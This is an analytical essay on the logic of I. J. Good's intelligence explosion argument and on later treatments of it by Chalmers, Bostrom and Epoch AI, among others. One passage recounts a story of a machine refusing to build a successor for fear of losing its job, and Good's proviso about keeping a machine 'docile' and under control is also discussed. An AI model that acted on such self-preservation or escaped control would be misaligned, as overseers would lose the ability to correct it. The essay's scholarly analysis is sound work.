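# The role of the generality premise in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

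## Good's argument in his own words

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability in which each generation of machines designs a better one. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. He imagined a machine that outdoes every human at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is one kind of intellectual work, so this machine could design better machines. Good concluded that human intelligence would be left far behind.

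Good assumed a machine superior to humans at everything, although designing the next machine requires only skill at machine design. The difference matters because machines may surpass humans at design before they surpass them at everything else. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think that companies may well automate research on artificial intelligence (AI) before most other work, because it is mostly digital and success in it is often easy to measure.

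Good (1916–2009) came to computing through codebreaking. He finished a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and went to Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, where he was the main statistician under Alan Turing and later under two other section heads. He also helped specify the second version of Colossus, an early electronic computer. His curriculum vitae (2004) then lists Manchester University, eleven years at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and a few weeks in 1958 and 1959 as a consultant to IBM, where his tasks included evaluating an early neural network. By 1965 he held a research fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory.

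### The passage of 1965

The argument takes up three sentences near the start of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper that is mostly about memory and meaning in the brain.

Good begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must beat the best person at every intellectual activity, and by a wide margin. Good does not list the activities or say how wide the margin must be. He compares the machine with individual people, not with research teams or whole professions.

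The next clause, "Since the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", depends on the word "all" in the definition. Because the definition covers every intellectual activity, including design, Good did not need to argue separately that his machine would be a good designer. He inferred that it "could design even better machines", but he did not say what makes one machine better than another.

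Good's "could" is a claim about ability, and a machine might be able to design a successor but decline to. Good knew a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it fears losing its job. He did not think this was a great obstacle, because the machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". He therefore allowed for a second route, in which one machine keeps improving itself without building a successor.

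Good said that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He gave no indication of its speed beyond the word "explosion", and he described no step after the first. As Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the passage only implies the repetition, in which each machine designs a successor that is better at design than itself. Good came closer to stating this in the paper's introduction, where he predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, on principles he declined to guess. Present-day authors tend to be more definite about speed. Chan and colleagues, for example, use "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less.

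The same sentence ends with "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". By Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, people are already far behind before the explosion starts, and the explosion then keeps widening the gap.

Good's last and best-known step is the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The proviso applies to the claim about the last invention and not to the explosion, so on his account a disobedient machine could set off an explosion just as well. Good left the proviso out when he repeated the "last invention" claim in the paper's conclusions.

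Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that such a machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, because the human race might become redundant.

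### Three earlier versions

When Good wrote that human intelligence would fall behind, he cited three of his own earlier pieces, evidently thinking they made the same point. But they set different conditions for the machine, and none requires it to be superior at everything.

The earliest is Good's *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1951), where he considered the threshold at which a machine would pass from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior. He wrote that it would probably reach that threshold "if the machine could do its own programming". In 1965 Good argued from overall superiority to skill at design, but here he took one skill, closely related to design, as the likely sign of overall superiority. He may have meant that programming is so demanding that only an all-round intellect could do it, or that a machine that can program itself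 will acquire whatever else it lacks. On the second reading, the machine could start out narrow.

Good gave the lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) at IBM in December 1958. Most of it concerns the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had proposed as a machine that could learn to tell shapes apart. Towards the end, Good considered what would happen if someone made an artificial brain. Once there is a machine "that is good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can put it to work "designing an even better machine". At this point, he said, an "explosion" will "clearly occur".

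Good didn't say what the first machine had to be "good enough" to do. The plainest reading is that it had to be able to design a machine better than itself, and the sentence doesn't require it to beat humans at anything. The surrounding text suggests a broader machine. Just before, Good had guessed that efficient intelligent machines would join a general-purpose computer to partly random networks, a division roughly like the one between the conscious and the unconscious mind, which sounds like a whole intellect. Just after, he said machines would take over "all the problems of science and technology", so that people would no longer have to work. But he put this takeover alongside the explosion and spoke of machines in the plural, so the breadth could belong to later generations of machines. The lecture therefore allows for a narrow first machine, though it doesn't describe one.

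It does contain another kind of threshold, a "critical size" that Good thought a mechanical brain would have to approach before it was really useful. The world would then pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured research that simulated intelligence on ordinary computers, which he expected to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He thought the machines' handling of matters would determine whether the outcome was a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. He guessed that the time needed was 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or roughly 13 to 30 years.

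The mathematician John von Neumann had used the same phrase a decade earlier. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, credits the intelligence explosion to Good's lecture but lists von Neumann's 1949 lectures as a near miss. Von Neumann held that automata below a critical size can only produce automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can produce more complex ones, and that this process can become "explosive". His condition is about an automaton's ability to construct other automata and does not involve a comparison with humans.

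Good's third piece is the 1962 essay "The social implications of artificial intelligence", from an anthology he edited. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes its central passage in a study of past AI forecasts. Good suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, one "totally unable to play draughts". A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more. A "further small percentage increase in cost" would then produce "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a machine "far more economical and larger". At that stage there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science".

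This is the most concrete of the four statements. The machine needs a genius's capacity to learn, an education, and knowledge of its own construction. Good also specified, for once, that a better machine would be cheaper and bigger. The machine is plainly a general learner, and "Newton and better" puts it at or above the top of the human range in scientific talent. But Newton did not surpass everyone at everything, and Good did not require the machine to. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost 10^8.7 dollars (about $500 million), give or take a factor of ten.

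Good did not use the strict "all" until 1965, and he did not explain the change where he made it. He cited the older versions in support of the new one, so it would be risky to infer that he had changed his mind. A likelier explanation is the kind of machine he expected people to build.

### The machine Good expected

In the 1965 paper Good assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a very large artificial neural network. He based this on a comparison with the brain. By his figures, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, all able to work in parallel, and he doubted that a machine doing one thing at a time could match it, especially at recall. His machine would be "ultraparallel", with millions of units operating at once. He proposed connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters and receivers, with the accuracy of the tuning representing the strength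 of the connection. The machine would also be able to use an ordinary computer and a multimillion-dollar information-retrieval system.

Such a network would learn from experience, through positive and negative reinforcement, rather than being programmed with a list of skills. Good wrote that its instruction "will resemble that of a child". In his sketch, each artificial connection has a fixed set of possible strengths. A connection has a small chance of moving up a step when the network uses it successfully, and a small chance of moving down one when it lies idle for long enough. Good thought the teaching would be easier if the machine were something of a robot, because a robot's activity is concrete.

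Good's machine would have to handle ordinary language "with great facility", so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Good also thought it very possible that natural language is an essential ingredient of scientific imagination, in which case a designer would need it. He expected people to ask the machine for translations, and perhaps for fine prose and poetry at high speed.

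A machine taught this way would be a generalist from the start. It would be fluent in ordinary language, and design would be one of many things it had learned. Good discussed specialised machines, namely chess programs, in the same section, but he valued them for what they could teach us about artificial intelligence and for what a chess player and a machine could do together. He expected such close partnerships to produce the best intellectual work until an ultraintelligent machine existed. He did not consider a machine that was good at designing machines but poor at everything else.

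Good also took ability to be cheap to add once a machine has reached the human range. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if anyone could build one, then "at double the cost, the machine could exhibit ultraintelligence". He offered no calculation for this guess, which resembles the one in his 1962 essay that getting from the ordinary baby to the baby Newton would take only a small further expense.

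The guess also implies that people build the first ultraintelligent machine, by spending more on a design that already works, and that the explosion begins only afterwards. The extra money buys an enlarged version of an ordinary all-round mind. If enlargement improves every ability together, as Good seems to have supposed, the result surpasses people in all of them, and the definition with "all" describes it naturally. These expectations about engineering explain why Good would write "all", but they don't show whether his inference needs the word.

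### Two premises

The generality premise is the assumption that the machine starting the explosion surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Good's 1965 definition includes a strong form of this premise, because it requires the machine to far surpass humans.

The design-only premise is the weaker assumption that the machine surpasses humans at designing machines, whatever its other abilities. Any machine that meets the generality premise also meets this one, because design is an intellectual activity. But a machine could design machines better than any engineer and still translate or write poetry badly, so meeting the design-only premise doesn't guarantee meeting the generality premise. Good never stated the design-only premise explicitly. He came closest with the "good enough" machine of his IBM lecture, but there he compared the machine with its successor and said nothing about human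 designers.

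## What "all intellectual activities" adds to the inference

Good's argument needs the generality premise only if some step uses more than the machine's skill at design. The list below gives the argument's steps, including some that Good left unstated.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at designing machines.
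4. So it could design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine could design a better one still, and so on, and each machine does what it can.
6. The improvements add up to an explosion and do not level off.
7. Machines leave human intelligence far behind.

Good stated steps 1 and 2. His phrase "even better machines" corresponds to step 4, his word "explosion" covers steps 5 and 6, and step 7 is the end of his sentence.

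### Where the argument uses "all"

The inference uses "all" to get from step 1 to step 3, because a machine that surpasses humans at all intellectual activities must also surpass them at design. But a machine could surpass humans at design without surpassing them at everything. Anyone who assumes only that it is better at design can start at step 3, and steps 4 to 6 are then as strong or as weak as they are in Good's argument.

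The design-only premise stipulates what Good inferred, that the machine is better than any human at designing machines. It still stipulates less than Good did, because he defined his machine as better at all intellectual activities. Defining either machine doesn't show that anyone can build it. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) makes the existence of a machine more intelligent than any human a separate premise, which needs its own support. The design-only premise leaves less to support, unless only an all-round machine could be a superior designer.

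The word "all" in Good's definition does ensure that the machine can design machines that are themselves good at design, which the inference requires. Skill in "the design of machines" could be narrower than that. The phrase covers gearboxes as well as computers, and a program that only designed better gearboxes than any engineer would not start an intelligence explosion. A version of the argument that drops "all" therefore has to specify the required skill.

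An argument of the same form can start from a much narrower superiority. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to his commentators, Chalmers recalls one that a teacher in a Berkeley audience suggested. A superteacher is someone we teach to be a better teacher than any who exists now. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The argument does not require the superteacher to be good at chess or engineering.

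Still, few people would expect a teaching explosion. Chalmers doubts that any simple extension of ordinary teacher training would produce a superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better, since the capacity of the human brain may impose diminishing returns. A superteacher who was also brilliant at everything else would still have pupils with the same brains. So the parody's weak points are in its later steps, and adding generality at the start would not fix them.

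### Activity by activity, or on one scale

Good's definition compares the machine with people one activity at a time. Nobody needs to weigh skill at chess against skill at poetry, because the machine surpasses people at both. The definition therefore requires a ranking within each activity and some idea of what counts as "far" ahead, but no single scale across all activities.

Readers often supply such a scale anyway. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks it most natural to read Good as assuming an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to both machines and people, and as claiming that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate. Chalmers also starts by assuming a measure that gives every system an intelligence value, although he later shows how to do without it. Reading Good this way fits his definition less well than it fits the end of his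 sentence, where "the intelligence of man" falls behind as if it were a single quantity.

The choice between the two kinds of comparison affects step 3. On a single scale, a machine could score very high because of its other abilities and still be a mediocre designer. Chalmers lists this among the ways the argument might fail, since more intelligent systems "need not be better designers". Good's definition rules this out, because a machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity surpasses them at design. Someone who replaces "all" with a high overall score therefore loses the only thing "all" contributed, the machine's superiority at design, and has to argue for it separately.

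*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) offers a mathematical version of the comparison. Agents act in various environments and receive rewards from them. To decide whether agent A is more intelligent than agent B, Alexander treats the environments as voters. Each votes for the agent that received more reward in it, or for a tie. If every environment votes for A, any sensible rule for counting the votes ranks A higher. If the votes are split, the result depends on the rule.

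Choosing that rule is hard. It should meet two modest requirements: it should respect unanimous votes, and its ranking of any two options should depend only on how the voters rank those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters and at least three options, every rule that meets both requirements is a dictatorship, in which one voter's preference always prevails. (Alexander's voters have three options, because they can vote for a tie.) Alexander avoids this result by having infinitely many environments vote. Non-dictatorial rules that meet both requirements then exist, but it is impossible to give a concrete example of one.

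Good's machine surpasses every human at all intellectual activities, so he could leave open how to weigh one ability against another. A machine that designs better than any human but persuades worse has no such across-the-board advantage. Anyone who calls it "better" than a human is either weighing design against persuasion or judging by design alone.

Good's argument could rest on superiority in design alone, as long as "design" covers more than a single fixed test. Alexander proves that for any agent and any one environment, another agent earns the same reward there by replaying the first agent's moves and ignoring everything that happens. A machine could likewise match a great designer on one known problem by repeating a stored answer. Design ability has to extend to new problems, and a machine may do better than human designers on some of these and worse on others. Even a premise limited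 to design therefore requires superiority across the relevant design problems, or some way of combining results on them into an overall score.

### Better at what?

When Good writes of "even better machines", he switches from comparing machines with people to comparing a machine with its successor, and "better" has several possible meanings.

By "better" machines, Good may have meant machines that are better at every intellectual activity. This reading follows the pattern of his definition and needs no common scale for comparing different abilities, but it sets a demanding standard. A successor that designed, proved theorems and translated far better than its predecessor, but wrote slightly worse verse, would not meet it. Even if a machine surpasses humans at every activity, it doesn't follow that it can design a machine that surpasses it at every activity. The standard would be natural if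 enlarging a machine improved all its abilities together, as Good seems to have supposed.

A much weaker meaning is "better at some given task", such as translation. Step 4 is then easy to accept. A superior designer could very likely build a machine that translates better than it does, just as people have built calculators that beat them at arithmetic. But a calculator can't design a better calculator, and a machine that excels at translation may be unable to design anything, so the process can stop after one generation.

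The process continues only if each machine designs a successor that is better at design than it is, so steps 4 and 5 require improvement in that one respect. Judging this improvement doesn't involve weighing design against poetry or persuasion, and the standard is the same for the successors of all-round and narrow machines. It also allows an all-round machine to have a successor that is better at design and worse at everything else. The generality premise describes the machine that starts the explosion and doesn't guarantee that its descendants are general too.

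The argument can look stronger than it is if the meaning of "better" shifts between steps. Step 4 is most plausible when "better" means better at some given task, step 5 requires it to mean better at design, and step 7 suggests better at everything. A sound version must keep one meaning or defend each change.

### From out-designing humans to out-designing oneself

Even when "better" means better at design throughout, step 4 does not follow from step 3. A machine that designs better than humans do (step 3) might still be unable to design something better than itself (step 4).

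In a world where every designer can build machines up to at most 90% of its own level, humans at level 10 can build machines up to level 9, and a machine at level 20, wherever it came from, can build machines up to level 18. That machine is twice as good a designer as the humans, but it can't build its equal. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, describes a similar case, in which a master-agent spends eternity designing better and better sub-agents that all remain below its own level. Good's words "even better machines" would fit these sub-agents, since he didn't say what the machines would be better than.

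Chalmers closes the gap at the start of his paper by considering where the first machine came from. A machine that is better than humans at design can design something better than the best machine that humans can design. If humans designed the machine itself, then it is no better than the best machine that humans can design. So it can design something better than itself. Writing H for the human designers, M for the machine, and best(X) for the best machine that X can design, the reasoning is

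best(M) > best(H) ≥ M.

The imaginary 90% world is no counterexample, because humans at level 10 could not have designed the machine at level 20.

This reasoning is valid, and it doesn't rely on the machine's other abilities. But it assumes, among other things, that the people the machine surpasses are the same people who built it. Good's machine surpasses any individual, but if a whole research community built it, it may still be unable to improve on their joint work. The same problem arises if the human designers had help from earlier machines.

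Chalmers's reasoning also assumes that a better designer is one whose best product is better. People often call a designer better for being faster or cheaper. A machine that produced designs of human quality in a tenth of the time would be better in this sense, but best(M) would only equal best(H), so it would not follow that the machine could improve on itself.

Finally, there has to be room for improvement, because no designer could surpass a machine that was already the best possible one. On Chalmers's reading, a machine humans have built can count as a superior designer only if a still better machine is possible, so the definition assumes there is room for improvement. Chalmers does give a reason to expect it, namely that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to bring human intelligence close to an upper limit.

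Alexander's paper on knowing agents gives a model in which no designer can create an agent more intelligent than itself. The agents are idealised machines that list, over endless time, all the facts they know in a certain mathematical language. Alexander measures their intelligence with ordinals, which are numbers that continue the counting sequence past infinity. Describing larger and larger ordinals involves repeatedly noticing a pattern and then going beyond it, which Alexander takes to require ever more intelligence. An agent's intelligence level is the smallest ordinal above all those it can recognise from programs describing them.

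If a designer knows its machine's code, and knows that everything the machine believes is true, it can work out which ordinals the machine will ever recognise and then describe one larger than all of them. So the designer always ranks above the machine. A descending series of ordinals must end after finitely many steps, so a line of machines in which each designs the next under these conditions must end too. Alexander concludes that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable, though it might still occur if, for example, two designers each kept part of the code secret from the other.

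The model's conditions are severe. Few designers could establish that a complex machine holds only true mathematical beliefs, and speed makes no difference because the agents have unlimited time. The model also doesn't refute Chalmers's reasoning, since humans who met its conditions could not have built a machine above their own level in the first place. But it does show that a designer's ability to build a machine above its own level is a substantial assumption. Generality doesn't guarantee this ability, because the theorem applies to any agent in the model, however much else it knows.

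Chalmers's reasoning about human designers covers only the first machine, because humans design only that one. He says similar reasoning applies to the next machine. It does if the next machine is better at designing machines than the first, as the first was better than its human makers. This requires that improving a machine also improve its ability to design machines. We can't infer that this holds for later machines from the fact that the first surpassed humans at everything.

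Beating humans matters less to the process than Good's sentence suggests. Each stage requires a machine that can design something better than itself, and superiority over human designers is one way to argue that the first machine can. Chalmers notes that the process could in principle begin with a system far below human level if it could improve itself, though he thinks it "not obvious" that any such systems will exist. The "good enough" machine of Good's 1959 lecture comes close to this condition.

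### Three scores

Abilities other than design have little effect on steps 4 to 6. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are just three intellectual activities, and that an all-round machine and a narrow one are equally good at design.

| | Design | Proof | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best humans | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All-round machine | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Narrow machine | 20 | 5 | 5 |

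If design ability doubles in each generation, it goes from 20 to 40, 80 and 160, and exceeds 20,000 after ten doublings. This happens whichever machine comes first. The assumptions so far don't determine the scores for proof and persuasion. The narrow machine's descendants might still score 5 for persuasion, half as much as the best human, or they might improve. The all-round machine's descendants might double both scores, stay at 20, or fall to 5 if each generation is built only to be better at design.

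Now suppose that each gain is half the last. Humans at 10 built a machine at 20, a gain of 10, so the next gains are 5, 2.5 and 1.25. Design ability rises to 25, 27.5 and 28.75, approaching 30 but never reaching it. Every machine in the series designs a better one, so steps 4 and 5 always hold, but there is no explosion. Again, it makes no difference whether the first machine was all-round or narrow. Chalmers gives a version in percentages, with gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which levels off about 21% above the starting point.

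The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument on these grounds. Chalmers replied that he had defined each new generation as exceeding the last by at least a fixed amount, which he set equal to the first machine's lead over its creator. In the example that amount is 10, so the machine at 25 would not count as a new generation. This definition answers McDermott's formal point, but it doesn't show that actual machines would keep making gains of that size, and Chalmers accepts that a critic can still question this.

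Doubling design ability with each generation doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the generations also have to be short. If each generation took twice as long to design as the one before, design ability would still double every generation but grow only roughly in proportion to time. Thorstad calculates that a quantity that doubles every two years takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold, while one that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350.

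Early doublings also do not show that later ones will follow. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Design ability might likewise double for a few generations and then make smaller and smaller gains.

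The doubling series and the halving series could even describe the same machines. Converting each score s in the halving series into 200 ÷ (30 − s) turns 10, 20, 25 and 27.5 into 10, 20, 40 and 80. The machines stay in the same order, but their scores now keep doubling instead of levelling off. Chalmers argues more generally that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with intuitive ones.

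Thorstad raises a related difficulty about what counts as acceleration. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals, going from 1 to 2 and then to 4, grows at a steady rate in relative terms but accelerates in absolute terms.

So step 6 requires more than the rankings that were nearly enough for Good's definition. Even someone who cares only about design needs a scale that measures how large an improvement is, perhaps based on how long a machine takes to solve a given design problem.

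### Leaving humans behind

The other abilities matter again at step 7. With the all-round machine, humans are behind from the start, and they stay behind even if design ability stalls just below 30. They also stay behind if the later machines specialise, because the original machine still exists.

Ten doublings could take the narrow machine's descendants past 20,000 for design while the best humans still beat them at proof and persuasion. It would then be misleading to say, as Good did, that "the intelligence of man" had been left behind. To reach his conclusion from the design-only premise, one has to add that growing skill at design brings the other abilities with it, either in the designing machines or in others that they build. Good didn't need to say this in 1965, because his definition already included those abilities.

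## The view that only an all-round machine would do

Good's inference requires only that the machine be skilled at design, but the generality premise may still matter in practice. If only an all-round machine could design better than people, anyone who assumed a machine with that ability would also be assuming generality. Many later writers kept a general machine in their versions of the argument. Most of them described the machine as general without saying why a narrower one would fail, but a few gave reasons.

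### Later definitions

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought Good's idea to a wide audience. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted "greater-than-human intelligence" and called its arrival the Singularity, because existing models of human affairs would stop working at that point. He quoted Good's passage and wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway".

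Vinge's condition is looser than Good's because it has no "all". He allowed for routes without a separate machine mind, such as close links between people and computers. He expected greater intelligence to speed up progress. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas people can simulate outcomes in their heads, and machines could do this far faster. He also described a scenario in which "our inability to automate the design work" is enough to prevent the Singularity, because computer hardware stops improving.

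One of Vinge's remarks does favour a broader machine, because it implies that extra speed does not give a mind abilities it lacks. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stayed closer to Good. His short essay *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) defined a superintelligence as a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, since "by definition, it would be much better at inventing than we are". This repeats Good's inference that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at design, but Bostrom used it only to support the claim about the last invention. His explosion starts earlier, with a "seed AI" that is advanced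 enough, and easy enough to modify, to make a smarter version of itself, and it results in superintelligence.

In his later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom changed his definition to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Good's deduction no longer follows once "virtually" is included, because a machine could surpass people in 99 domains out of 100 and the exception could be machine design. Bostrom's argument still holds, because he allows an explosion to start from a system that is weaker than people in most respects but talented at AI research.

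Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had used a similar standard in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They treated intelligence as the ability to achieve goals efficiently across many domains, which rules out a chess program however well it plays. Yet the feedback loop they describe begins once people have built a machine that designs AI better than people do. Breadth matters more to their account of what such a machine could do to everyone else.

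### Qualified to work in a laboratory

Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel made generality a condition for an intelligence explosion. Both worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with as wide a range of abilities as a person has. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), they named one "absolute prerequisite" for an explosion: an AGI must become "smart enough to understand its own design". They reasoned that some people would be able to understand how the AGI works, and that an AGI has every form of intelligence people have, so a sufficiently able AGI could understand its design too.

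Loosemore and Goertzel added that generality alone would not be enough. A machine that could do any household job might be no more capable of AI research than most people are, and research would then continue at the pace of human thought. They held that the explosion starts when "a sufficiently well qualified AGI turns up for work" at a research laboratory. But if qualification is what matters, a machine that understood AI design but could not do housework would serve just as well. They treated generality as the way to become qualified but did not argue that it was the only way.

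Generality matters more in their answers to objections. They wrote that if the machine's software proved too complex to improve, the machine could develop faster hardware instead. If experiments were slow, it might invent quicker ones. If money ran short, its usefulness in finance and defence would attract investment. A machine that could only write software would have fewer of these options, so generality makes an explosion more likely without being necessary for one.

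The futurist Peter Bishop questioned the prerequisite in a reply printed with the 2012 version of Loosemore and Goertzel's chapter. He pointed out that people do not understand the design of their own minds, yet the argument assumes that they can build an AGI. An AGI might likewise build a successor without understanding itself, especially if it were a neural network. Bishop also expected the machines to work in teams, as human engineers do, each contributing its own expertise. A team of specialists could then have the necessary breadth even if no single machine did.

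### When the weakest ingredient sets the pace

A better reason for requiring breadth is that design draws on many abilities. Designing an AI system requires analysing methods mathematically, reading earlier work, running experiments, judging which ideas are worth trying, and coordinating the people or machines involved. Strength in one of these may be worth little without the others. For example, a brilliant programmer who can't tell good ideas from bad ones will waste time building bad ones.

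*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a mind to an engine, which is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components". Following a standard theory of human intelligence, it divides general intelligence into ten broad abilities and stresses that most complex tasks use several at once. Advanced mathematics, for example, requires both mathematical knowledge and the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing new long-term memories would average 90% but have a form of amnesia.

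Suppose design ability equals the lowest score among the abilities it requires, and proof is one of them. Then the narrow machine in the earlier table, with 20 for design and 5 for proof, could not exist. A machine with 5 for proof would score at most 5 for design, half the score of the best humans, so it would not meet the design-only premise.

A machine can also meet that premise and then stall. Suppose design has four ingredients (mathematics, programming, experiment and judgement), and the best human designers score 10 in each. A new machine scores 20 in the first three and 12 in judgement. If the lowest score sets the design score, the machine's is 12, so it out-designs people. It can build a successor with double its scores in the first three ingredients, but it cannot improve judgement. The same is true of each successor, so the design score stays at 12. The table gives the design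 scores under this lowest-score rule and under three more lenient ways of combining the ingredients.

| Generation | First three ingredients (each) | Judgement | Design: lowest score | Design: harmonic mean | Design: geometric mean | Design: ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 40 | 12 | 12 | 25 | 30 | 33 |
| 3 | 80 | 12 | 12 | 33 | 50 | 63 |
| 11 | 20,480 | 12 | 12 | 48 | 3,186 | 15,363 |

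Under the lowest-score rule, design ability never rises above 12. Each machine builds one that is twice as good in three respects but no better at design, so these are not "even better machines" in the sense Good's argument needs. If an all-round machine scored 20 in every ingredient and could double them all, its successors would score 40 and then 80.

The four rules belong to one mathematical family, which Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses to measure how general a system is. The same formula can describe how the ingredients of design combine. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

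((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p).

The number p controls how far strength in one ingredient can make up for weakness in another. The formula gives the ordinary average when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity.

With the harmonic mean, the machines' design ability approaches 48, four times the judgement score, but never exceeds it. With the geometric mean, it grows by about 68% per generation without limit. So an ingredient that nobody can improve may stop the process, cap it or only slow it down. There is always a cap when p is below 0, though it may be high, and there is none when p is 0 or more.

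The lowest-score rule is probably too strict. Fourati does not use it as a practical measure because the total changes only when the lowest score does. In the 2025 test results that Hendrycks and colleagues report, OpenAI's GPT-4 and its successor GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so GPT-5 would count as no improvement under the rule, although the average score rose from 27% to 57%. Users had partly made up for the missing memory by putting whole codebases into the model's working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this inefficient and expensive, but it let strength in one ability compensate for weakness in another.

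### Research as a broad job

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI reach a similar conclusion in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) by examining the tasks researchers do. They take 14 tasks of medical scientists from a US occupational survey and judge whether a machine could do each by abstract reasoning alone, meaning with only linguistic, logical or mathematical skills, including coding. By their count it could do six, such as writing grant applications, but only one of the five most important. The other four include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

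Erdil and Barnett then had a language model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in much the same way, and again found that a lot of the work requires physical presence or complex use of a computer. A machine that could take over research completely would have to manage long projects, work with human teams and operate equipment. They expect machines to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before any machine can do all this, so they reject the view that AI will automate science first and everything else afterwards.

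Medical science is a poor stand-in for machine design, however, because AI research is mostly digital and improving a training algorithm doesn't require tissue samples. Both fields do require managing long projects and coordinating with others. But Erdil and Barnett's argument is mainly about the order of events. Even if machines learn shop work before research because shop work is easier, they may not need to do shop work in order to do research. A machine that can do most jobs adequately would also fall far short of the one Good described.

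Their second argument is closer to the weakest-ingredient argument. People have been automating parts of research for a long time, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and more recently AI coding tools, yet science has not accelerated dramatically, as one would expect if the parts left to humans limit the overall speed. Those parts have not disappeared. When two of the group's writers asked in October 2026 whether AI could automate AI research, Epoch AI's answer was still "Not yet".

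Erdil and Barnett apply the same reasoning to experiments. Research needs data as well as thought, and if more of one can't easily replace the other, extra thinking eventually achieves little. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. A value of 1 corresponds to p = 0 in the formula above, and lower values correspond to a negative p. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They think a value that low would end an acceleration based on software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold. They know of no good estimate for AI research, and the manufacturing figure is only weak evidence about it.

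In any case, an all-round machine with the same computer chips as a specialist in AI research would face the same limit on experiments. Its breadth would help only if it could get more chips, for example by speeding up work throughout the semiconductor industry. Erdil and Barnett think this would require using AI widely across that industry and probably beyond it.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R and D*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI research might be automated early compared with other jobs done at a computer. AI researchers are expensive, so the incentive to replace them is strong. The work is lightly regulated, and AI companies know it well and hold detailed records of it. The reply also calls science a "strong-link problem", in which the best ideas matter and the bad ones do little harm, unlike surgery, where a surgeon has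 to be reliable every time.

This answers the weakest-ingredient argument only in part. Suppose that one in a hundred of a machine's ideas is good and that a quick test identifies the good ones. A hundred independent attempts then give it a 63% chance of at least one success, and five hundred give it more than 99%. Repetition can therefore make up for a weak ingredient. But if the machine can't carry out some essential stage at all, such as devising the test, every attempt fails, however many it makes.

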